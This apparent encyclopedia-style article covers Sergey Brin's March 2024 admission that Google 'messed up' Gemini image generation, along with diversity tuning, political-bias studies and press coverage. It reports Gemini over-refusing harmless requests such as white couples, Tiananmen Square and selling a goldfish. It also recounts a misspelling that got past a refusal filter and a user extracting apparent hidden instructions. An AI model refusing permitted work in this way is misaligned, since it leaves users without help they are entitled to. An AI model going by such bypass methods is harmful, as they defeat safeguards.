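# Sergey Brin's admission that Google "definitely messed up" Gemini image generation (March 2024)

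## The Gemini image controversy before Brin spoke

On 2 March 2024, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told developers that the company had "definitely messed up" image generation in its Gemini chatbot, mostly because it had not tested it thoroughly. Nine days earlier, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Users had been posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms, along with screenshots of it refusing to draw white couples. Complaints about its written answers followed, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost tens of billions of dollars in market value.

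### The chatbot and its image generator

Google uses the name Gemini for both a consumer chatbot, which competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the family of language models that runs it. Google launched the chatbot in 2023 as Bard. On 8 February 2024, Sissie Hsiao (2024), the vice president in charge of the chatbot, announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that it would take the models' name. The same post introduced a phone app and a paid tier at $19.99 a month. Below, "the Gemini app" means the chatbot, on the web or on a phone, and "the Gemini models" means the language models.

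The pictures came from a different model, Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* described it as a diffusion model, which starts from random visual noise and refines it step by step into a picture matching a written description. Google had introduced Imagen 2 in December 2023. Google's *Release updates* (2024) confirm that it reached the chatbot on 1 February 2024, so the feature spent its first week under the Bard name.

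Image generation was free and worked in English in most countries. According to TechRadar's *Google Bard finally gets a free AI image generator*, it was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and users had to be 18 or over. People in most of Europe therefore could not try the prompts that Americans were soon posting.

In its launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google said it put an invisible watermark in every picture, filtered out requests for named people, and tried to limit violent, offensive and sexually explicit content. The announcement did not mention race, gender or historical subjects, so users had no notice that Google had also adjusted the feature to show a range of people.

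Google had earlier been much more reluctant to release this technology. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the researchers behind the first Imagen warned in 2022 of harassment, misinformation and "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and that Google decided against a public demonstration partly for those reasons. The AP attributed Google's later change to competition after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

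### The pictures and the refusals

The feature had been out for almost three weeks when the controversy began. In the days before 21 February, a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He posted the results of prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", in which nearly all the women appeared to be people of colour. Adi Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, published by the technology site The Verge, that right-wing accounts then took up the complaint and began requesting images of historical figures and groups, where the results were much harder to defend.

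The German soldiers are the best documented of these. One user asked for a German soldier in 1943 and was refused, then tried again with a misspelling, "1943 German Solidier", and got several pictures of people of colour in German uniforms. This suggests that a filter was already blocking the correctly spelled request and was easy to get round. The New York Times exchanged messages with the user, who would not give a full name, and reported the incident in an article that the Bangkok Post also ran, as *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. A colleague of Robertson's got a similar set from the mobile app, showing what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

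Robertson also asked for a US senator from the 1800s. The chatbot called the results "diverse", and some of the senators looked like Black or Native American women. In reality, the Senate had no female member until 1922, and that senator was white.

The evidence for the other famous examples is thinner. Posts on X showed Founding Fathers as people of colour, but when Robertson tried the prompt on 21 February, the results were almost exclusively white men in wigs. Google may have changed something by then, or users may have posted only the most striking results from many attempts, since an image generator gives a different picture each time. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* and NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* both listed a female pope among the pictures in circulation, but neither reported reproducing it.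 The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images it described. Google never disputed that the feature had produced pictures of this kind.

The refusals were a separate fault, which many critics considered worse. According to screenshots described by The New York Times, the chatbot drew Chinese and Black couples on request but declined to draw white couples. It replied that it could not generate images of people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", to avoid harmful stereotypes. Because the chatbot applied this rule only to white couples, it looked like discrimination. Axios also reported that users who asked for straight couples had received gay ones. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, collected further cases in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024): the chatbot answered a request for a Norman Rockwell image with a lecture on "harmful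 stereotypes", and it provided pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler.

Gemini also refused some requests that had nothing to do with white people. When the Associated Press tested the tool on 23 February, it could not get images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Engineers use the term over-refusal when a system declines a harmless request because it wrongly treats the request as sensitive. Robertson found that by 21 February the desktop chatbot would not draw German soldiers of the Nazi period or an American president from the 1800s, and it refused another Verge reporter's request for Vikings. Google may have added some of these blocks as emergency measures, so it is hard to say how the feature had behaved a week earlier.

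### From first statement to apology

Google responded on X on Wednesday 21 February, acknowledging "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promising to fix them immediately. But it said that producing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep designing for a global user base when prompts were open-ended, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical contexts, which "have more nuance to them" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, Fortune).

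Neither statement addressed the refusals to draw white people. A day later, on Thursday 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any images of people and said it would release an improved version soon. Users who asked for an image of a person got a message saying that Google was working on the feature and would notify them when it returned.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine and other businesses, published the apology on Friday 23 February. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and blamed tuning that failed to allow for cases where showing a range of people made no sense, and a model that had become more cautious than Google intended. Raghavan now addressed the refusals directly, writing that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images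 of any particular group. The post also stressed that the chatbot was separate from Google Search and from the underlying AI models, a distinction with obvious commercial value to a company that depends on search advertising.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned but would not rule out more embarrassing results. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that this disclaimer was disappointing. Ghosh considered accurate or inoffensive results "a fairly low bar" for a company with so much data.

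### The complaints about text answers

The pause covered only images, and over the following weekend critics turned to the chatbot's text replies. On Sunday 25 February the pollster Nate Silver posted Gemini's reply to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* reproduced the reply, in which Gemini first wrote that it was not possible to say definitively. Silver called on Google to shut Gemini down, judging it several months from ready.

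In the technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson listed other requests that Gemini had refused, to help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels and help sell a goldfish. He acknowledged that some of the disputed answers were absurd and others merely controversial. Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, answered that it was "difficult to say definitively". By the time NPR wrote about that question, the chatbot was answering that Stalin had been directly responsible for millions of deaths.

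A single screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a loaded question is weak evidence, because the same prompt can produce different answers and people post the bad ones. Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner made a more useful comparison, which Douthat reported, by making two opposite requests. The chatbot argued in favour of having no children but would not argue in favour of having many. If it were simply avoiding contested subjects, it should have refused both requests.

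Google blamed the images on a tuning mistake, but that could not explain an evasive written answer about Hitler, because Imagen 2 generates images and plays no part in written replies. Raghavan's apology addressed such answers only with a general warning that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics". By 27 February, Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) described criticism shifting from images to text, and Brin later addressed the text answers too.

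Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research division, DeepMind, spoke at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on Monday 26 February and estimated when Gemini would again generate images of people. Bloomberg News' *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) gave his estimate as the "next couple of weeks". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ carried a longer quotation with a looser estimate, "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", and reported his concession that the tool had not worked as Google intended. The feature was still off when Brin spoke that Saturday.

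On Tuesday 27 February, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to all staff. Semafor's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls AI tool's responses completely unacceptable* published the note, in which he addressed both text and images and promised changes to how Google tests and launches products. Pichai wrote that some responses had "shown bias", without specifying against whom. Fortune (2024) presented the note as an admission that the company had openly favoured ethnic minorities, a much stronger claim than the words it quoted support.

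### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Published figures for Alphabet's loss in market value run from $70 billion to almost $97 billion, mainly because they cover different periods. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* gave the lowest figure on Monday 26 February, the first trading day after the apology. While the market was still open, it reported a fall of as much as 4.4% and a loss of more than $70 billion. At the end of that week, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces 'Clear and Present Danger' of Falling Short in AI* (2024) reported an $80 billion loss, which is the best figure for the one-day drop. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* used Dow Jones data from the pause on 22 February until after Pichai's memo. Over those days the shares fell 5.4%, taking $96.9 billion off a company worth about $1.8 trillion, while the S&P 500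 lost 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%.

So the fall was specific to Alphabet, but it is less clear how much of it the pictures caused. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI" just as AI was about to change how they search, and Alphabet made most of its money from search. Investors had also sold the stock a year earlier over doubts about Bard's accuracy. In the full Bloomberg article, carried by the South African site TechCentral, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein was more optimistic. He did not have a buy rating on the shares, but he thought Google would be best placed to combine AI answers with web results once consumers trusted them.

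### Anti-white bias or a clumsy correction

Musk, who owns X and has his own AI company, denounced Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming" and did much to spread the story. The New York Post put the story on its cover, which House Republicans reposted with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Some accounts presented the pictures as part of a conspiracy against white people, and Robertson found at least one that used a coded antisemitic reference to assign blame.

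The more careful critics' arguments did not depend on a conspiracy. Thompson complained on X that Gemini would "straight up refuse to depict white people". Douthat argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description of the results rather than an insult, and thought the text answers pointed to an underlying worldview. The strongest argument for bias is that the pictures, refusals and written answers all leaned the same way, which random error would not produce. This shows a bias in the product, but not whether anyone at Google wanted the particular results that caused the outrage.

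Others thought Google was right to want variety when someone asked for an American woman, but wrong to impose it on images of Wehrmacht soldiers. Even some of the accounts attacking Google agreed, including one that had posted the images of German soldiers and objected only to the lack of nuance. The underlying problem was not unique to Google, since image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and tend to exaggerate the patterns in them. Robertson cited a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which a prompt for "a productive person" produced only white figures, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour. Google's own Photos service had labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google responded by stopping the service from labelling anything as a gorilla, a restriction still in force in 2024.

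The Week's *Artificial history* made a complaint that fits neither camp, arguing that Google had erased real historical crimes by tailoring the past to modern manners. Robertson made the same point about the senators, since images of Black and Native American women in a nineteenth-century Senate hide the discrimination that kept them out.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thought Gemini's failure to draw white people was a bug, not a policy, and hoped Google would say so explicitly. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, published on the day of the pause, also quoted Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI. Willner said Google's intervention was not "exactly elegant" but thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work. He guessed, from outside the company, that the people doing that work had lacked the resources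 to get it right "in the time available".

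## What Brin said at AGI House

Brin spoke at a hackathon where developers were building things with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that Google had announced two weeks earlier and had not yet put into the Gemini app. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*, reported that the model could process more data at once than any other on the market. Brin gave a short introduction and took questions, and the first was about the images Gemini had generated.

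### The setting and Brin's position

Brin spoke at AGI House, which 404 Media described as an organisation that holds events for AI entrepreneurs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The house is in Hillsborough, a town south of San Francisco, though several outlets placed it in San Francisco itself, including Fortune in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). A newsletter from AGI House (2025) gives Hillsborough as the address for a later Google event, and in another issue AGI House recalled Brin's visit as a milestone in "our own living room".

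In his introduction, Brin said that Gemini 1.5 Pro had started as part of a "scaling ladder" experiment, in which researchers train progressively larger models to see how performance changes with size. It turned out much more capable than Google expected, and the company did not want to wait to let people try it. Someone then asked for his reflections on "the Gemini art". According to 404 Media, Brin muttered that he had not expected to talk about it that day, and people laughed nervously. He was improvising, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any single word.

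Brin founded Google with Larry Page in 1998 and stepped down as president of Alphabet in 2019, so he was not speaking as an executive. Fox Business' *Google co-founder says company 'definitely messed up' on Gemini's image generation* noted that he still sat on the board and owned more than 360 million shares, which made him one of the largest shareholders. Nolan, in *Sergey Brin Says Google 'Definitely Messed Up'*, pointed out that a December 2023 white paper on Gemini also listed him as a "core contributor". But Brin told the developers that he wrote little code, mostly to debug or to understand how a model worked, and he did not mention any part in testing the image feature, so his account of the testing may well have been second-hand.

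### Why the pictures failed

Two transcripts of the session are public. *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024) is the output of Whisper, a speech recognition program. It is labeled unedited, although its publisher had a chatbot split it into paragraphs and improve the spelling and grammar. It still contains obvious mishearings, such as "Rock" for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, from the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, has corrected names and tidier sentences. The two transcripts and Fortune's quotations from the video agree on most of the answer about Gemini.

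Brin began with the admission that made the headlines, "we definitely messed up on the image generation", and continued, "I think it was mostly due to just not thorough testing." Most of the coverage kept the hedges "I think" and "mostly".

Poor testing can explain why Google did not catch the pictures before its users did, but not why the system produced them. Brin's phrase also leaves open what went wrong with the testing. Google might have run too few tests, run many that did not include historical subjects, or seen the problem and launched anyway. His answer fits the first two possibilities better than the third.

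He then said that the pictures had upset a lot of people "for good reasons". Google's first public statement had defended variety in the pictures, but Brin did not. He did not say which complaints he thought were justified, so the remark does not amount to agreeing that Google had discriminated against white people.

Later in the session, a developer asked whether people would ever understand how these models work. Brin thought they could, but said it took a great deal of time and study to establish why a model could do any particular thing. He said a newly trained model had "a thousand different capabilities you could try out". That is a fair description of why testing is hard, but a weak excuse here, because a tester could have found the fault simply by asking for a picture of a German soldier in 1943.

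### Two reasons for left-leaning answers

Most of Brin's answer was about text. He said the pictures had prompted people to test the underlying text models deeply, and he distinguished between two effects they had found.

Brin said that any text model, "whether it's ours, ChatGPT, Grok", would say some strange things under deep testing, including things that "definitely feel far left". He conceded that Google's own model needed work and that the company had not "fully understood" why it leaned left in many cases, but said this was not the intention.

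The second part is more damaging, and a summary can easily omit it. Quartz reported both parts, but it paraphrased the first as saying that other language models could make similar errors, and placed this just after describing the historical pictures. Fortune's summary was similar. Brin had compared Gemini with its rivals only on written answers, and did not claim that ChatGPT or Grok would have drawn the same soldiers.

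The industry-wide claim is also a weaker defence than it sounds. Brin said that any model would give far-left answers "if you try hard enough". That is probably true, but a persistent user can get most models to say almost anything. It matters more whether a model leans one way when people ask it ordinary questions, which researchers have since measured.

### Measurements of political slant since 2025

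In the largest test of this kind, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. The subjects included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. More than 10,000 people in the United States rated the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

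This supports Brin's main point and his choice of examples. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant to the left, about four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Google's models had the least perceived slant of all and were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

In another respect, the study goes against Brin. The researchers chose questions that resembled what ordinary users might ask, so getting a left-leaning answer didn't take much effort. Such answers were also a long way from "far left". One answer that people rated as left-leaning, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was an argument for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

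The method measures perception, and Hall acknowledged that an accurate answer may not look neutral to everyone. The researchers found that telling a model to take a neutral stance made its answers seem less biased, so at least some of the slant is easy to change. The study did not examine the version that caused the outcry, so it does not show how far Google's models had moved since early 2024.

Two AI companies have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines political bias and describes an automated way to measure it. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. The results, as reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, are closer to Brin's picture of a fault that appears under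 pressure. OpenAI's models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI, which was testing its own models against its own definition of bias, also reported that GPT-5 had 30% less bias than its earlier models.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared its models with competitors' in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and AI models graded the responses. It checked, among other things, whether a chatbot engaged with both requests in a pair or dodged one. This is a much larger version of Tim Carney's comparison of opposite requests about having children. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

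These scores measure how evenly a model treats the two sides, not which way it leans. They also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias.

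Other evidence suggests that AI models judge political content poorly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles by political position. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Gemini is a closed model, meaning that Google does not release it for download, and the same audit found that closed models scored as markedly more culturally progressive than open ones.

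Questionnaires that place a model on a political map give the simplest but probably the least reliable results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that every model except one release of Grok has scored to the left on both economic and social questions. It also warns that the questions are arbitrary and that a score in the exact centre doesn't necessarily mean a model is neutral. Models from the same company vary a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the furthest left on both scales, while its much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

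The measurements support Brin's claim that a lean to the left was common across the industry, but not the suggestion that users had to go looking for it. If Google's models could score close to neutral in 2025, the lean was not inherent in the technology.

### "At least 80% better"

Brin also told the developers that Google had improved the model over the past week, and that they should now find it "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He was talking about written answers, and Gemini was still not generating pictures of people, so the figure does not measure whether Google had fixed the image generator.

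Brin did not say how many test cases there were, where they came from or what counted as better. The qualification at the end matters most, because an improvement on known test cases may not carry over to new prompts. Suppose a company collects 100 prompts that gave bad answers, works on them for a week, and finds that 80 now give good ones. It can truthfully report an 80% improvement. An outsider then writes 1,000 new prompts, on which the old model would have failed 100 times. The new model might fail only 20 times if the engineers corrected a common cause, but 95 times if they only added special handling for the subjects on their list. The company would report the same figure in both cases, so finding out which had happened would require testing the model on prompts the engineers had not worked from.

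A list of known failures has another weakness, because chatbots do not always give the same answer twice. If each of those 100 prompts produces a bad answer half the time, and critics posted the bad ones, rerunning the list on the unchanged model would produce about 50 good answers, and half the failures would appear to be fixed.

Nolan reported that when Business Insider asked Gemini whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm, Gemini replied that the comparison was "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate". That was clearly a better answer. But this was perhaps the most widely shared prompt in the affair, so a good reply to it is little evidence of how Gemini would answer questions nobody had posted.

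### The model in the room

Brin told the developers that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they had come to try, should not have much of the leftward lean. According to the Whisper transcript, he added that Google did not expect it to have strong leanings, "even though this one hasn't been thoroughly tested that way", and suggested they could try it.

If Brin said this, he had just blamed a public failure on poor testing when he offered developers a model that Google had not thoroughly tested for a closely related fault. The circumstances were different, since the developers were experimenting with an early version and Brin was open about the limited testing. Still, his reassurance was based only on what he expected, and Google had presumably not expected the soldier images either.

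The exact wording is uncertain because it depends on a machine transcript that gets other words wrong. Ben's Bites left the sentence out of its cleaned version, and Fortune, Fox Business and Business Insider did not quote it. Speech recognition can easily drop or add a "not", but this sentence only makes sense with the negative, because "even though" has to introduce a reason for doubt. The transcript is probably right about the substance.

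Someone later asked Brin whether he would try again with Google Glass, the computer built into a pair of spectacles that he had championed a decade earlier. Brin blamed himself personally, saying he had made bad decisions. He had tried to push Glass as a product when it was "more of a prototype", and he should have set people's expectations accordingly. He did not connect this with Gemini, but it was the same kind of mistake he had described at the start of the session, releasing something to the public before it was ready.

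### The press coverage

The phrase "definitely messed up" was quoted much more widely than the rest of Brin's answer. Fox Business put it in the headline, with the admission that Gemini "leans left" directly underneath. It also described the original fault as bias against white people, which Brin had not said. Nolan gave more attention to Brin's remarks about rival chatbots and thought he seemed to be pushing back against some of the criticism. Both readings have a basis in the transcript, since Brin conceded one point and contested another within a few sentences.

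GB News wrongly reported that Brin had been addressing Google staff at an internal meeting. Search Engine Roundtable's *Sergey Brin at Google Gemini 1.5 Hackathon* (2024) includes a post on X complaining that he had failed to acknowledge any problem with the chatbot itself, though he had spent most of his answer on it. That mistake may have come from short clips of the opening line, which were circulating by then. 404 Media found that the most popular person in the video was a man in the audience wearing a shirt with a pattern of breasts.

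Google did not immediately respond when Fortune and Business Insider asked for comment.

### How his account compares with Raghavan's and Pichai's

Brin's explanation is consistent with the ones Google had already given. Raghavan had blamed faulty tuning and an over-cautious model for the pictures and the refusals, while Brin named the check that should have caught them. Pichai had admitted bias to staff without giving a cause or saying which way it ran. Brin was more candid than either about the direction, though he admitted that Google could not yet fully explain the bias.

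## How diversity tuning produced the wrong images

Image generators tend to draw stereotypes unless someone intervenes, and Google had tuned Gemini to avoid that. The tuning led to the wrong images, a fault that more testing might have caught.

### Stereotypes and earlier fixes

*Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the image generator Stable Diffusion gave stereotyped results for ordinary prompts about traits, occupations and even objects. Some of these pictures were also factually misleading. Stable Diffusion produced the Washington Post's "person at social services" pictures, but The Guardian's *'We definitely messed up'* (2024) pointed out that 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States are white. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that men and white people still dominated the output across four generations of Stable Diffusion.

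A company can retrain its image model on more balanced pictures, which is expensive, or it can change the user's request before the model receives it, which is cheaper. OpenAI chose the cheaper method for DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described a technique for prompts that mention a person but no race or gender, such as "firefighter." In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

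OpenAI did not explain how its diversity tuning for DALL-E 2 worked, but users found out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed an unfinished prompt, "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". Apparently the system had added the word to the end of the prompt, and the image model drew it on the sign. OpenAI then confirmed to New Scientist that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, weighted by the world's population (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022). Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster".

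### Google's two causes

Raghavan wrote that Google wanted Gemini to work well for users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. In the apology, he attributed the wrong images to tuning that made no exception for requests that "should clearly not show a range", and to a model that had become too cautious "over time".

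The first cause explains the images of soldiers, but the second only partly explains the refusals. A model that had just become too cautious about ethnicity should have refused to draw Black and Chinese couples too. Raghavan did not explain why the model treated "white" as a more sensitive word, what "over time" meant for a feature that was three weeks old, or where in the system Google had applied the tuning.

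### The pipeline that insiders described

The most detailed account of the system comes from Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, published by the technology outlet Pirate Wires. Solana's unnamed sources, some of them close to the project, described this sequence:

1. The user asks for a picture, and the Gemini chat model recognises the request.
2. The chat model sends it to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite prompts for diversity.
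3. The smaller model expands the prompt. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on.
4. The image model checks the new prompts against safety rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people, then generates the pictures.
5. It checks the finished pictures for safety violations and returns them to the user.

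A third language model generated synthetic data, or artificial training examples, for the rewriter, based on a "preamble" about diversity that ran to several pages. Google then trained the rewriter, a smaller model, on these examples using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

This design could easily miss exceptions. A model trained on examples learns their general pattern, so if few of the examples involved historical subjects, the rewriter would probably have treated a request for a Viking the same way as a request for a mechanic. Solana did not report what the examples contained, so this is a guess.

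If the account is right, Imagen 2 may have worked correctly, because it received a request for a Black German soldier and generated one. The safety checks would not have stopped the picture, because it showed no child, real person or self-harm.

### How good the evidence is

Raghavan's post is the strongest source because Google used it to publicly admit a fault. It establishes that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people and that this tuning caused the historical errors. It does not mention prompt rewriting.

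Solana's account is specific and technically plausible, and OpenAI had already used a similar method. But it relies on anonymous employees, many of them angry with their employer, and his article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. One source said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours on this", a figure that nobody outside Google can check.

The weakest evidence is what the chatbot wrote about itself. Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, got Gemini to produce what looked like its hidden instructions, including a line telling it to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so". The Guardian cautioned that Gemini might have invented them. When an engineer pressed Gemini on whether anything had been added to his request for a leprechaun, it replied that it had added words such as "diverse" and "South Asian". That reply isn't proof,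 because a chatbot can give a plausible answer to a leading question without any record of what happened, though the Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story* called it "direct, incontrovertible proof". Zhang's test of DALL-E 2 was much better evidence, because the added word appeared in the picture.

Grogan's text is also hard to reconcile with the pipeline Solana described. If Google had trained its rules into a separate rewriter, the chat model would not have needed written instructions that it could recite, unless Google used both methods. Google very likely rewrote prompts, but the number of models involved and the wording of the instructions are uncertain.

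A system seeking only variety could still produce sets with no white Viking or pope, contrary to another of The Daily Wire's arguments. If a rewriter chose evenly among five ethnic groups, only one of them white, about 41% of four-picture sets would include no white person, and users would naturally post those sets. But chance alone would not explain a system that almost never drew white people when asked for Swedish women. None of the three mechanics in Solana's example is white, so the rewriter may have favoured other groups.

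### Three prompts and one rule

Suppose the rewriter added a range of ethnicities and genders whenever a request involved people but did not state their ethnicity or gender. This rule is close to OpenAI's description of its 2022 method and to the text Grogan extracted.

The rule works well for the prompt "a person walking a dog", because the user didn't specify the person's appearance and any adult could plausibly be walking the dog. Without the rule, the image model would default to the appearance most common in its training pictures.

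"A white veterinarian with a dog" is one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should follow exactly. The rule should leave the ethnicity unchanged because the user has stated it. The request could fail if the rewriter varied the ethnicity of every person anyway. A similar instruction that users extracted from a version of DALL-E applied to "ALL images with people". The request could also fail if a separate safeguard refused it because of the word "white". Screenshots of requests for white couples showed refusals, which suggests that the safeguard was the cause in those cases.

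"A German soldier in 1943" does not mention ethnicity, so the rule treats it like the dog walker. But the nationality and the date make it very likely that the soldier was white. The rule checks only whether the prompt mentions ethnicity, so it adds "Black" or "Asian", and the image model follows the new prompt.

An exception for historical subjects would fix the images of the soldier but not every case. A request for "a Swedish woman" isn't historical. Most Swedish women today are white, but not all, so a good answer would show some variety, though much less than for the dog walker. Getting this right requires information about the people in the request, which a language model often has but a simple rule doesn't.

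### Diversity and historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such instructions reduce factual accuracy. They built a set of 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, and used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or gender. Two people checked a sample of 130 and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion instead.

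Each model drew the participants with and without an added request for diversity. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers scored each picture by how many categories it correctly showed as present or absent. DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% with either of two diversity instructions, and Stable Diffusion's fell by between three and five percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, is less reliable because it depends mainly on DALL-E 3's gender results, where one row is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion.

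DALL-E 3 was inaccurate even without the instruction. The researchers improved its accuracy by having a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and add the relevant facts to the prompt. With the diversity instructions still in place, accuracy rose to 68.6% and 69.5%, above the original score. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. It sometimes correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then proposed ways to change that.

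In *FACT-OR-FAIR* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues proved that some conflict between accuracy and diversity is unavoidable. If a question has four possible groups and one correct answer, a model that is always right must always name the same group, so it scores 0 for diversity. A model that spreads its answers evenly scores 1 but is right only 25% of the time. By their formula, a model that is right 70% of the time can score at most about 0.68 for diversity.

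The proof applies to repeated answers to the same question. It doesn't rule out a system that varies the people it shows walking dogs but keeps German soldiers historically accurate, provided the system can tell the requests apart. Image models are bad at this on their own. Huang and colleagues tested four of them with requests such as portraying the group with the highest poverty rate. The models got the race right between 22.5% and 30.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

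Ordinary bias tests can miss this kind of fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that a model can pass many of them by ignoring race, even where race matters. In one example, Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Some newer tests check for overcorrection. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark, prompts image models to generate faces of historical groups to detect what it calls "overkill fairness".

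### Newer image models

Overcorrection is still easy to provoke. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Google's Imagen 4. Asked for a chief executive with no mention of diversity, Imagen 4 drew only white people. When told to show diversity, it drew no white people; 89% were Asian and 11% Black. The same instruction cut the share of white software engineers from 100% to 10%. Each result comes from only 10 pictures, and the percentages leave out anyone who was not Asian, Black or white, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the shift away from white people is clear enough, and it is the same failure that users complained about in 2024.

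Without such an instruction, a later Google model had the opposite problem. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 images with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana) from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-classification software labelled 95.9% of the faces as white and none as Black or Asian, and it labelled 93.7% as women. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced a similar share of white people, but mostly men.

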